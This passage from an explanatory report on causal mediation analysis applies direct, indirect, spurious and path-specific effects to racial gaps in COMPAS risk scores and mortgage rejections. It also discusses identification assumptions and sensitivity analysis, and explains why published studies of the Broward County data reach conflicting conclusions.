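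The parts can cancel out. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the observed gap was less than one point, even though the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in size. A score can therefore satisfy statistical parity, with equal rates of high scores in both groups, while race still affects individual scores. For this reason, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) defines a stricter standard, causal statistical parity, which requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero.

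The results also depend heavily on which variables the analyst includes and whether each is treated as a confounder or a mediator. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the gender gap in low incomes in US census data twice. In the first analysis, education was the confounder and weekly working hours the mediator, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 points of a 19-point gap. In the second, the confounders were family relationship and native country, the mediators were hours and occupation, and 97 percent of a 17-point gap was spurious, almost all of it through family relationship. But that variable has categories such as "husband" and "wife", so it partly records gender itself and is a doubtful confounder.

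### Effects along a chosen route

The standard fairness model groups all the mediators together, but some questions concern only one of them. Suppose that race may influence a person's juvenile record $J$ and adult record $A$, that a juvenile record may lead to a longer adult one, and that both records affect the score. Race can then affect the score in four ways: directly, through the juvenile record alone, through the adult record alone, and through the juvenile record and then the adult record.

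Pearl defined a *path-specific effect* as the change in the outcome when a change in race travels only along chosen routes. At each arrow on a chosen route, the analyst passes on the changed value. At every other arrow, the analyst passes on the value from before the change. For the route through the juvenile record and then the adult record, the effect is

$$E\big[Y(0,\,J_0,\,A(0,J_1))\big] - E\big[Y(0,\,J_0,\,A(0,J_0))\big]$$

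In the first term, the adult record depends on the juvenile record the person would have had as a black child, $J_1$, while the score depends directly on the juvenile record they would have had as a white child, $J_0$. The calculation therefore needs both juvenile records for the same person. Pearl noted that this effect cannot be estimated from ordinary data even without hidden common causes, so it requires stronger assumptions than the natural effects do.

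In a linear model without interactions, the effect along a route is the product of the effects along its arrows. Suppose that being black leads to 0.5 extra juvenile offences and, by a separate route such as heavier policing of adults, to 1 extra adult offence on the record. Each juvenile offence leads to 2 further adult offences. The score rises directly by 0.4 for each juvenile offence, 0.3 for each adult offence and 0.2 for being black.

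| Route from race to the score | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Juvenile record only | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adult record only | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Juvenile record, then adult record | 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 | 0.3 |

The total is 1 point. A simpler report might give one figure for each mediator, as Daniel and colleagues suggest, but it would have to assign the last route to one of them. All the routes through the juvenile record add up to 0.5 points, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know how much biased juvenile courts contribute. Assigning the last route to the adult record instead would reduce the juvenile record's share to 0.2.

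Interactions give the analyst many more decompositions to choose from. Daniel and colleagues show that with two mediators, each of the four effects has eight versions, depending on which race the analyst assumes along the other routes. Of the possible combinations of versions, 24 add up to the total effect. The analyst can avoid choosing among them by measuring each effect with all the other routes held at white defendants' values, but the four effects then generally won't add up to the total.

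## What must be assumed to compute these effects from data?

In the invented examples, we knew how race, records and scores were related. An analyst of real defendants has only a table of each person's race, age, record and score, and must use it to infer scores that nobody received. *Identification* means showing that the table and a set of assumptions together allow only one answer. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, suggest imagining infinite data to separate this problem from that of having too few people in the sample. More data can make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct the error caused by a false assumption.

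One basic assumption, called consistency, is that a black defendant's recorded score is the score that an intervention setting their race to black would produce, and that it does not depend on anyone else's race. The second part could fail if a police force has a fixed number of patrols. If officers stop one man more often because of his race, they have less time to stop his neighbours, so his race affects their records and therefore their scores.

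### Hidden common causes

The analyst must also assume that, after adjustment for the measured confounders, race has no unmeasured common cause with the record or the score. In the example with the 30-point gap, black defendants were younger on average, and the correct split was 13 direct, 15 indirect and 2 spurious points. Without data on age, the same method would give 15 direct and 15 indirect points, counting the 2 points due to age as direct discrimination. ProPublica's data include age but are less helpful with a factor such as birthplace, which may be linked to race through segregation and to the COMPAS educational scale through the quality of local schools.

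The record and the score must have no unmeasured common cause either. Even an experiment that randomised race would not guarantee this, because people's records would still develop as they normally do. Nguyen and colleagues call this condition "always an untestable assumption". Neighbourhood is an obvious reason to doubt it, because heavy patrols can lengthen a resident's record and a shortage of local jobs can raise the same person's score on the COMPAS vocational scale.

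Suppose that half of each racial group lives in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and that race has no direct effect on the score. Everyone starts with a 20 percent chance of a high score. A long record adds 40 points to that chance, and living in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood adds 20. The shares with long records are:

| | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
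| White defendants | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Black defendants | 100% | 20% | 60% |

An analyst without data on neighbourhoods would compare black and white defendants with the same record. But among defendants with short records, 29 percent of white defendants and no black defendants live in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods. Among those with long records, 100 percent of white defendants and 83 percent of black defendants do. White defendants therefore have higher scores on average at either record length. The mediation formula gives a direct effect of −5 points, as if the score favoured black defendants, and an indirect effect of 17 points when the true figure is 12. A real direct bias of 5 points against black defendants would have shown up as zero. If black defendants more often lived in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, the error could go the other way.

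### Overlap between groups

Data on neighbourhoods would remove this confounding, but the analyst would also need *overlap*, meaning that the data must contain people of the relevant race for every combination of characteristics that the calculation uses. The direct effect depends on how the score treats black defendants with short records in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, and this example includes no such defendants.

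Nguyen and colleagues point out that overlap is the only one of these assumptions an analyst can check in the data. Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the analyst adds variables to control for confounding, since each one divides the defendants into smaller groups. An analyst using regression can miss a lack of overlap because the equation produces an estimate even for combinations of characteristics that no defendant in the data has. ProPublica's regression, for example, applies the same odds ratio for race to every age and criminal record.

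### Assumptions across two worlds

To estimate the natural direct effect, the analyst must also assume that the record a person would have had if white carries no information about how they would be scored if black, once the confounders and the record used for scoring are fixed. In symbols,

$$Y_{1,w} \perp W_0 \mid Z$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". This is a *cross-world* assumption. An experimenter who could set race and record at will would observe $Y_{1,w}$ for some people and $W_0$ for others, but never both for the same person.

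The example with the 28-point gap shows how much depends on this assumption. Imagine 100 people scored as black. If they all had short records, 30 would get high scores, and if they all had long records, 80 would. If a long record never lowers anyone's score, 30 people score high with either record, 50 score high only with a long record, and 20 never score high.

If the 100 people were white, 30 of them would have long records. We need to know how many of these 30 are among the 50 whose scores depend on the record. Under the cross-world assumption, half of them are, or 15, so 45 people would score high and the direct effect would be 13 points. Without it, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 30 people, so the number of high scores could be anywhere from 30 to 60 and the direct effect anywhere from −2 to 28 points. No amount of experimental data on race and records would narrow this range.

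*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) proposes an alternative that avoids the cross-world assumption by dividing the exposure into parts that a future trial could vary separately. For a risk score, these might be the race that police perceive and the race that the assessor perceives. The analyst must then defend the claim that each part affects the score only through its own route.

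### The recanting witness

The cross-world assumption is especially doubtful when race influences something that affects both the record and the score. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this makes it impossible to compute the effect along chosen routes. This happens when a variable on a chosen route also has an excluded route to the outcome. They called such a variable a *recanting witness*. The calculation needs its value under one race for the chosen route and its value under the other race for the excluded route, as if a witness had changed their story.

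Their example was AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors use to treat it, so an analyst cannot separate the effect through antibiotics from the rest of pneumonia's effect. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers patients take, so an analyst can compute the effect along that route.

To prove the result, Avin and colleagues constructed two models that agree in every possible experiment but give different path-specific effects. Recast in terms of juvenile records, the models are:

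| Share of people | Model 1, if white | Model 1, if black | Model 2, if white | Model 2, if black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Record | No record | Record | Record |
| One third | No record | Record | No record | Record |
| One third | No record | Record | No record | No record |

In both models, a third of people would have a juvenile record if white and two thirds if black. Anyone with a juvenile record also gets an adult one. A person with either record gets a high score, and so do half of those with neither. If everyone were white, 67 percent would have high scores.

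Now suppose we want only the effect of race on the score that goes through the juvenile record and then the adult record. As in the earlier formula, the score uses the juvenile record a person would have if white, and the adult record that would follow from the juvenile record they would have if black. In model 1, everyone then has at least one record, so everyone scores high and the effect is 33 percentage points. In model 2, a third of people have neither record, so 83 percent score high and the effect is 17 percentage points. Experiments cannot tell the models apart because they show how many people would have a juvenile record if white and how many would if black, but not whether these are the same people.

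With a juvenile and an adult record, an analyst can still estimate three effects under the usual assumptions about hidden common causes: the direct effect of race, the effect through the adult record alone, and the combined effect of both routes that begin with the juvenile record. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that separating those two routes generally requires stronger assumptions. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. This is why multiplying the effects along each arrow gave a separate figure for every route in the earlier linear example.

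Neighbourhood is a recanting witness if race influences where people live and an analyst wants the total effect that passes through criminal records. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, describe the resulting problem, which complete data on neighbourhoods would not solve. The analyst must adjust for neighbourhood because it affects both the record and the score, but doing so also blocks the route from race to neighbourhood to record to score, which is part of the effect the analyst wants.

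One solution is to treat neighbourhood and record as a single block of mediators, as in the standard fairness model. This gives no separate estimate for records, which matters if a court permits the use of records but forbids the use of neighbourhood. Another is to estimate only the effect of race on records that does not pass through neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues show how to do this without data on neighbourhood, using two measured stand-ins for it. The method requires strict independence assumptions. For example, one of the stand-ins must have no association with race or criminal record among people from the same neighbourhood. The stand-ins must also carry enough information to distinguish different kinds of neighbourhood.

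### Interventional effects and the mortgage study

*Interventional effects* avoid the cross-world assumption because the analyst gives a white defendant a record drawn at random from those that similar people would have if black, rather than the record he himself would have had as a black man. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes this as shifting the distribution of the mediator, whereas natural effects use each person's own value. With good data on neighbourhood, an analyst can estimate interventional effects even if race influences where people live.

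Using interventional effects changes the question. They add up to the effect of changing race and also assigning records at random. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that this generally differs from the ordinary total effect of race. Miles (2022) identified a more serious problem in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*: the interventional indirect effect can be positive even if race affects nobody's score through their record.

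For example, suppose there are two counties of equal size. In the first, biased policing gives every black defendant a long record and every white defendant a short one, but the risk score ignores records. In the second, everyone has a short record, but anyone with a long one would get a high score. Race therefore affects nobody's score through their record. But if the analyst pools the counties, half of the records drawn for black defendants are long, and half of the people who receive them live in the county where records affect the score, so the interventional indirect effect is 25 percentage points. It would be zero if the analyst drew records separately within each county.

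In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) used interventional effects to study 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State. Lenders rejected 17.0 percent of black applicants and 9.5 percent of white applicants. After adjusting for the income and racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small local area, Rajamanickam estimated a gap of 7.9 percentage points. About 1.9 points were direct (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6), and about 6.1 were indirect (4.1 to 8.0), through debt, loan size relative to the property's value, income and credit score.

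Rajamanickam wrongly argues that the method works even if hidden factors such as inherited wealth affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. The proof treats the rejection rate among applicants who have a given level of debt as the rate that all similar applicants would have at that level. These rates can differ if people with more debt also have less family wealth and lenders take that wealth into account. Nguyen and colleagues list the absence of such hidden factors as one of the conditions for interventional effects. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean health spending that lacked data on disease severity, describes the advantage of interventional effects in its own case as "one of definition rather than of identification".

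The credit scores in the mortgage study are another weakness. Rajamanickam did not have the actual scores and inferred them from interest rates on approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for rejections. The inferred scores, which serve as a mediator, therefore depend partly on the outcome, and this could exaggerate the indirect effect. The 1.9 points are not a safe lower limit on direct discrimination, although the paper claims they are.

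### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who does not trust the assumptions can report a range of possible effects, as in the example above, where the direct effect was between −2 and 28 points. Rho and colleagues developed a way to do this when there may be hidden common causes. Their program samples thousands of models that fit both the data and a causal diagram, calculates the effect in each, and reports the middle 95 percent of the results. Because the observed variables are categorical, the program can represent every possible hidden cause using a limited number of categories.

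The ranges can be too wide to be useful. When Rho and colleagues applied the method to sex in the COMPAS data, the range for the indirect effect of being male on the chance of a high score ran from −6 to 17 percentage points. For age, the range for the spurious effect was 42 points wide. These ranges leave out the most extreme 5 percent of the sampled models and depend on how the program samples them, so they are not absolute limits.

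Sensitivity analysis leaves the point estimate unchanged and shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn it. In a simple case without interactions, the error in the estimated direct effect is the hidden factor's effect on the score multiplied by how much more common the factor is among black defendants than among white defendants with the same record. If living in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a high score, it could fully explain a direct effect of 13 points only if it were 65 percentage points more common among black defendants. People who know the county can judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

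The *E-value* summarises this kind of calculation in one number. If $RR$ is the estimated effect expressed as a ratio of risks, then

$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the mortgage study, a direct effect of 1.9 percentage points raises the rejection rate from 9.5 percent to about 11.4 percent, a ratio of roughly 1.2. This gives an E-value of 1.68, so a hidden factor could account for the entire direct effect if it were associated with both race and rejection by risk ratios of 1.68. Rajamanickam treats only values well above 2 as robust. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the E-value is only about 1.1, so even a weak hidden factor could make the direct effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

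Another approach is to repeat the analysis for a range of assumed strengths of hidden confounding. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) builds this into a fairness audit. In one test, sex had a direct effect on the outcome, an effect the audit's rules prohibited. The estimated effect was 0.204, and the lower confidence limit stayed at or above 0.172 at every strength tried. Testing a range is more informative than reporting a single estimate, but it does not cover confounding stronger than the auditor chose to test.

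### The diagram as an assumption

All of these methods still depend on the choice of confounders and mediators, as the two analyses of census incomes did. Rajamanickam treated census tract characteristics as confounders. If race influences where people can live, these characteristics are mediators, and Rajamanickam expects that reclassifying them would increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct one. Similar choices affect estimates from the COMPAS data.

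Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared estimates of the effect of gender on death among 299 people with heart failure under two diagrams. One was based on a medical expert's advice and the literature, and an algorithm inferred the other from the data. Switching to the algorithm's diagram changed the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0 percent and the direct effect from −6.9 to +3.2 percent. That diagram kept only one mediator, ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat), and moved the other variables from the indirect to the spurious part.

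The change of sign is weak evidence about gender and heart failure, because the direct and indirect estimates under the expert's diagram had standard deviations of more than 39 percentage points. It is also unclear which diagram is better. The expert's diagram contained loops, in which variables influence each other in a circle, and standard causal diagrams do not allow loops. The algorithm found only 7 of the expert's 27 links, and with 299 patients it could easily have missed real ones.

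## What do causal analyses of the COMPAS data find, and why do they disagree?

Published causal analyses of the Broward County data disagree about whether race affects the COMPAS score. The clearest disagreement is between two papers that share an author, Elias Bareinboim, and use nearly the same variables. One attributes more than three-quarters of the racial gap in high scores to effects of race, and the other attributes none of it to such effects.

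### Race as a cause of the record

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim applied the standard fairness model to the data, with age and sex as confounders and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. They let race influence the mediators because policing and criminal justice may be biased. They compared white defendants with all non-white defendants and estimated the effects twice, once for COMPAS's high-risk classification and once for actual rearrest within two years. In percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals, the parts of the two gaps are:

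| | High-risk classification | Rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Total | 17.5 | 8.2 |

A positive number in this table widens the gap between non-white and white defendants. The paper prints the indirect and spurious effects with minus signs because it measures them as changes from non-white to white. The causal explanation formula subtracts them, so the parts add up as follows:

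$$\text{Score: } 6.00 - (-7.73) - (-3.75) = 17.48 \qquad \text{Rearrest: } -0.08 - (-5.06) - (-3.17) = 8.15$$

The 17.5-point total is smaller than the 24-point gap between black and white defendants in ProPublica's tables, most likely because the non-white group also includes Hispanic defendants and others.

The estimated direct effect on the score implies that another 6 percent of the white defendants would have been rated high-risk if COMPAS had treated them as non-white and their ages and records had stayed the same. The estimated direct effect on rearrest is close to zero, and the two intervals do not overlap. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that COMPAS rated non-white defendants as riskier than white defendants who had the same listed record and were equally likely to be arrested again. This is compatible with Northpointe's finding that black defendants had slightly more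 new arrests than white defendants with the same rating. As the earlier example of a biased tool showed, an imperfect score can be too harsh on one group and still produce that pattern.

The indirect effect is also larger for the score than for rearrest, but some of that difference may come from dividing scores into high and low. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that, under the standard fairness model, the best possible probability score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome it predicts. Applying a cutoff to the score can change those effects. In the paper's example, a company that knows only its applicants' sex has hired 49 percent of the women and 51 percent of the men, so an accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women,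 which widens the gap from 2 to 100 percentage points.

A cutoff can enlarge an effect in this way, but it cannot create a direct effect where the underlying score has none, because people with the same score always fall on the same side of the cutoff. The 6 points must therefore have another explanation. When Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method of *Mind the Gap* to COMPAS, they again found a direct effect in the score but not in rearrest, and they traced this direct effect to a small minority of defendants. But this time the indirect effect was smaller in the score than in rearrest, so the finding about the direct effect is the more stable of the two.

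*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) used the same diagram to find which confounders produce the spurious part of the gap in rearrest. It uses a slightly different measure, comparing white defendants' actual rearrest rate with the rate all defendants would have if everyone were white. The difference was 2.6 points, of which age accounted for 2.2 and sex for 0.4.

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) treats age differently, with an arrow from race to age in its causal diagram. The part of the gap that comes from age therefore counts as an indirect effect of race. The paper presents its results only as a breakdown of the gap under this diagram, not as an estimate of the causal effect of race. That caution is sensible, since race does not change a person's age.

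Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, examined how much of the variation in rearrest each characteristic explains. Age explained the most. Race explained a larger share among older defendants than among younger ones, and the reverse was true for sex. An average effect of race across all defendants, such as the estimate near zero above, could therefore hide differences between age groups.

### A diagram with no route from race to the score

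Rho and colleagues let an algorithm draw much of the diagram. They first reduced each variable to two values:

- black, or any other race
- under 30, or over 30
- female, or male
- a misdemeanour charge, or a felony charge
- up to two prior offences, or more
- a score of 1 to 5, or a score of 6 to 10

They then ran Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that infers possible causal links from patterns of statistical independence. FCI removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once certain others are held fixed. It can determine the direction of only some of the remaining links, so the researchers used background knowledge to settle the rest. For example, they ruled out arrows from the criminal record to race, and they allowed a two-headed arrow, which stands for a hidden common cause, wherever the algorithm's output permitted one.

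In the final diagram, no chain of one-way arrows leads from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero whatever the data contain. The whole gap, which Rho and colleagues estimated at 23 to 28 points, is spurious.

This estimate is less informative than it seems, because if race has no effect on the score, the spurious effect is just the difference in the rate of high scores between black defendants and everyone else. That difference, 25.4 percentage points, can be read directly from the data. The interval around it is about 4 points wide, as an ordinary confidence interval for two groups of this size would be, so it reflects sampling error and not uncertainty about hidden causes.

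Rho and colleagues describe the result as how much a non-black person's chance of a high score would rise if that person had been black. In their own diagram, that increase is zero. The 25-point gap is a difference between two groups of people, and changing someone's race would not move them from one group to the other. The researchers still regard this spurious gap as evidence of racial bias, arguing that an algorithm might infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against black defendants.

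Rho and colleagues' results for age suggest how much their method can detect. COMPAS uses age, and Rudin and colleagues found that the score depends heavily on it. Yet Rho and colleagues' interval for the direct effect of being over 30 runs from −23.5 to +0.1 points, so their method could not quite rule out that COMPAS ignores age.

### How the same data support both diagrams

The earlier example of a 28-point gap shows how both conclusions can fit the same data. That example assumed that race influenced defendants' records, and the gap split into 13 direct and 15 indirect points. Suppose instead that race has no effect on records but is associated with another factor that lengthens them, such as the district where a family settled long ago. The data on race, records and scores could be identical, but the 15 points would now be spurious. If another hidden factor explained why black defendants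 had higher scores than white defendants with the same record, the other 13 points would be spurious too.

No available statistical test can settle which of these accounts is right. Plečko and Bareinboim assumed that the causal arrow runs from race to the criminal record and that no hidden factor links the two. Rho and colleagues allowed hidden factors and arrived at a diagram in which race has no effect on the record. Both assumptions are hard to believe. Rho and colleagues' diagram requires that race have no influence on anyone's record, although they had introduced the subject with a diagram in which judges' bias gives black defendants longer records. Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram requires that age and sex be the only factors that link race to criminal records without being effects of race.

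Studies of other data have the same problem. In the heart-failure study by Nagesh and colleagues, FCI also drew the second diagram, which gave very different results. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) tested the problem on artificial data by changing which arrows an algorithm was allowed to draw. Under one set of assumptions, the results pointed to discrimination. When the researchers forbade an arrow from the protected attribute to one of the other variables, the results pointed to no discrimination, but with considerable uncertainty. The uncertainty disappeared when they also forbade an arrow to a second variable.

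The two COMPAS papers also use different groups and cutoffs. Plečko and Bareinboim grouped Hispanic defendants with black defendants, while Rho and colleagues grouped them with white defendants. This helps explain why the total gaps differ (17.5 and 25.4 points), but not why the papers reach opposite conclusions, because regrouping people cannot by itself turn an indirect effect into a spurious one.

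### Matching and weighting

Other researchers have compared black defendants with similar defendants of other races without drawing a full causal diagram. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, used data on 3,373 black and white defendants from ProPublica's file on violent recidivism. They matched each black defendant with white defendants who had similar characteristics and compared the COMPAS predictions. With full matching, their preferred method, the odds of being predicted to reoffend were 1.87 times as high for black defendants as for similar white defendants.

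The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.9. Khademi and Honavar tried four ways of matching, and the other three gave odds ratios of about 2.1, 1.4 and 1.3. The last two were not statistically significant. They also reported that all four results withstood a test for hidden confounding. That test measures how strong a hidden factor must be before a result stops being significant, so it has no clear meaning for the two results that were not significant.

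Matching also changed the estimate very little. ProPublica's regression for the violence score gives probabilities of 9.6 and 17.0 percent for its reference defendant, which implies an odds ratio of about 1.9. Matching avoids some assumptions about the form of the regression equation, but both methods can adjust only for variables in the data.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) applied several such methods to a larger set of COMPAS records to compare black defendants with everyone else. One method gives extra weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their own racial group, which makes the groups similar on average. Another discards people who have no good match. The third, called a causal forest, repeatedly divides the data into small groups of similar people and compares the races within each.

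| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.190 | 0.015 |
| Matching, three versions | 0.124, 0.159 and 0.176 | 0.016 to 0.017 |
| Causal forest | 0.124 | 0.016 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concluded that race causes black defendants to receive scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people. The units of their estimates are unclear, but the upper estimate, 0.19, does not mean that scores are 19 percent higher under either of two possible readings. Their appendix names the decile score, which averages 3.58, as the variable of interest. If the estimates are in deciles, 0.19 is about a fifth of a decile, or 5 percent of the average score. If the outcome is instead a yes-or-no high rating, 0.19 means that black defendants are 19 percentage points more likely to receive a high rating.

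The choice of controls is a more serious problem. The article says the comparison holds criminal history fixed, but its list of variables contains no measure of prior offences. The list includes sex, year of birth, marital status, legal status, custody status and the recommended level of supervision. That recommendation presumably follows from the COMPAS assessment. If so, holding it fixed removes part of the difference the study is meant to measure. The data also contain three scores for each assessment (for failure to appear, recidivism and violence), so the 60,789 records represent only about 20,000 assessments. Unless the analysis accounted for this, its standard errors are too small.

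Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that causal methods overcome the criticisms of ProPublica's work. These methods relax the assumption that the effects follow a particular equation, but they still assume no hidden confounding, and that assumption was the main weakness of ProPublica's regression.

### Direct effects or total effects?

Both papers describe their estimates as average causal effects of race, but whether these are total or direct effects depends on the controls. Matching people on prior offences removes any effect of race that passes through those offences, leaving a direct effect. Khademi and Honavar matched on the characteristics in ProPublica's file other than race. Their phrase "all other things being equal" suggests that these included the criminal record, in which case their estimate of 1.87 is a direct effect.

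Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they controlled for criminal history, which would make their estimates direct effects too. With the variables they list, however, the estimates are neither direct nor total effects, because they include effects of race that pass through prior offences but leave out those that pass through custody or marital status. Race could influence custody, for example, if judges set higher bail for black defendants.

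*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) estimates the natural direct effect of race, comparing black with white defendants. Its causal diagram has prior convictions as the only mediator and age and sex as confounders. The estimated direct effect on rearrest is an odds ratio of 1.3, which would raise the white rearrest rate in ProPublica's tables from 39 percent to about 46 percent.

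For the COMPAS score, they reported an odds ratio of 2.1 and judged the tool to be "severely discriminatory". They did not have the COMPAS formula, so they fitted a model that predicts a high score from prior convictions, age and sex, and left out race because Northpointe leaves it out. If the score really depended on those three variables alone, changing a person's race while keeping the three fixed would not change the prediction, so the direct effect of race would be zero and the odds ratio would be exactly 1.

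Nabi and Shpitser could obtain 2.1 because their calculation did not impose this condition. It required only that the average score for people with the same convictions, age and sex agree with the fitted model, and allowed scores within that group to differ by race. The figure therefore describes a racial difference that remains in the actual scores after adjustment for those three variables, not what a formula without race would do. They wrote that a white defendant's odds of "recidivism" would be 2.1 times higher if he were black, but the outcome here is a high score, not a new arrest.

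A later paper with the same first author, *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024), returned to rearrest as the outcome. It estimated a direct effect of 4.4 percentage points for black compared with white defendants, again with past convictions as the only mediator. The paper's margin of 0.2 points describes how the estimate varied over 100 random divisions of the same data. The uncertainty from the limited sample is probably much larger, since Plečko and Bareinboim's interval for rearrest was 2.6 points on either side.

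How past convictions are coded could explain part of the difference between the estimate of 4.4 points and the one near zero. The formula used by Nabi and colleagues gives this variable only two values. Suppose that each past conviction adds 3 points to the chance of a new arrest and that race has no direct effect. If black defendants with convictions have on average two more than white defendants with convictions, their chance of a new arrest is 6 points higher. An analysis that records only whether someone has a conviction would count those 6 points as direct. If 60 percent of white defendants have a conviction, the estimated direct effect would be 3.6 points.

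Put side by side, the estimates are:

| Study | Groups compared | Outcome | How the diagram or method treats the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plečko and Bareinboim | Non-white and white | High-risk rating | Mediator | Direct 6.0, indirect 7.7, spurious 3.8 points |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | Non-white and white | Rearrest | Mediator | Direct −0.1, indirect 5.1, spurious 3.2 points |
| Rho and colleagues | Black and all others | Score of 6 to 10 | Not affected by race | Direct 0, indirect 0, spurious 23 to 28 points |
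| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | Black and all others | COMPAS score, units unclear | Missing from the list of variables | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Khademi and Honavar | Black and white | Predicted reoffending | Probably matched | Odds ratio 1.87 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Black and white | High score | Mediator | Direct odds ratio 2.1 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Black and white | Rearrest | Mediator | Direct odds ratio 1.3 |
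| Nabi and colleagues | Black and white | Rearrest | Mediator with two values | Direct 4.4 points |

Every study of the score found that black or non-white defendants had higher scores than other defendants with the same measured characteristics, except the study by Rho and colleagues, which ruled out such a difference in advance. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because the studies use data from the same county and lack many of the same variables.

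### What a direct effect means when race is not an input

Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the direct effect of race on the raw score would be exactly zero in a causal diagram that contained all the inputs. Plečko and Bareinboim, however, describe COMPAS as an algorithm based on race, age, sex and criminal record. If it did use race, a direct effect would have an obvious meaning, because the formula could add points for being non-white.

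Police officers can see a person's race and may respond to it, which could produce a direct effect of race on rearrest. But a direct effect on the COMPAS score has to come from something the analysis left out or got wrong.

The public data leave out a great deal. Rudin and colleagues counted how many of the questionnaire items behind each part of the two recidivism scores they could reconstruct:

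| Part of the score | Items available | Recidivism score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| Vocational and educational problems | 0 of 12 | General and violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |

They had added probation records from the county clerk to ProPublica's data, so researchers who use only ProPublica's file have even less information. Some variables in the causal studies are not inputs to COMPAS. For example, the degree of the current charge is not on Northpointe's list of inputs for the general score.

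Missing questionnaire answers could easily produce an apparent direct effect of 6 percentage points. Suppose that, among defendants with the same age and record, 50 percent of non-white defendants and 20 percent of white defendants report serious trouble finding work, and that such trouble raises the chance of a high-risk rating by 20 points. The 30-point difference in employment trouble would then create a 6-point difference in high-risk ratings (30 × 0.2). An analyst without the employment answers would report all 6 points as a direct effect of race.

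If the analysis included the employment answers, those 6 points would belong to another part of the gap, because the formula does not respond to race itself. If employers turn away non-white applicants because of their race, race affects employment and the 6 points are indirect. If the difference in employment comes from something only associated with race, such as where families lived when local factories closed, the 6 points are spurious.

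A difference of this size is realistic, since Rudin and colleagues' results imply a racial difference of very roughly 0.22 raw points after adjustment for age and criminal history. In Northpointe's composite norm group, the medium band contains 30 percent of people and is about 0.6 points wide, so a shift of 0.22 points could move around 11 percent of the group across a cutoff in the band. Scores in Broward County may be distributed differently, but a small difference in raw scores is enough to produce a "direct effect" of several percentage points.

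The missing answers also make the indirect effects unreliable. Rudin and colleagues warn that the variables in a model will stand in for those left out. If people with many prior offences also tend to have drug problems, a model without the drug answers will attribute some of the effect of drug use to prior offences. Part of the 7.7 points that Plečko and Bareinboim attribute to the criminal record may therefore be due to drug problems that the public data do not record.

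Errors in the available variables can have a similar effect. ProPublica took criminal records from Broward County, while COMPAS staff also interview defendants and may learn of arrests elsewhere. Counting charges instead of arrests, or using broad age bands like those in ProPublica's regression, can also make two defendants look alike when their COMPAS inputs differ.

Staff may also fill in the questionnaire differently depending on the defendant's race. For example, an interviewer might hear the same vague answer about drug use from two men and record a problem for the black man but not for the white man. The formula applies the same rules to both men's recorded answers, but race has influenced one of its inputs. In the public data, this would look like a direct effect of race on the score. This explanation is the closest of all to discrimination in the everyday sense, but none of the studies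 can distinguish it from a real difference in drug use.

Different data would be needed to test each explanation:

| Explanation for the "direct effect" | Data that would test it | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing questionnaire answers | Each defendant's full answers and raw score | Race no longer predicts the score once all inputs are held fixed |
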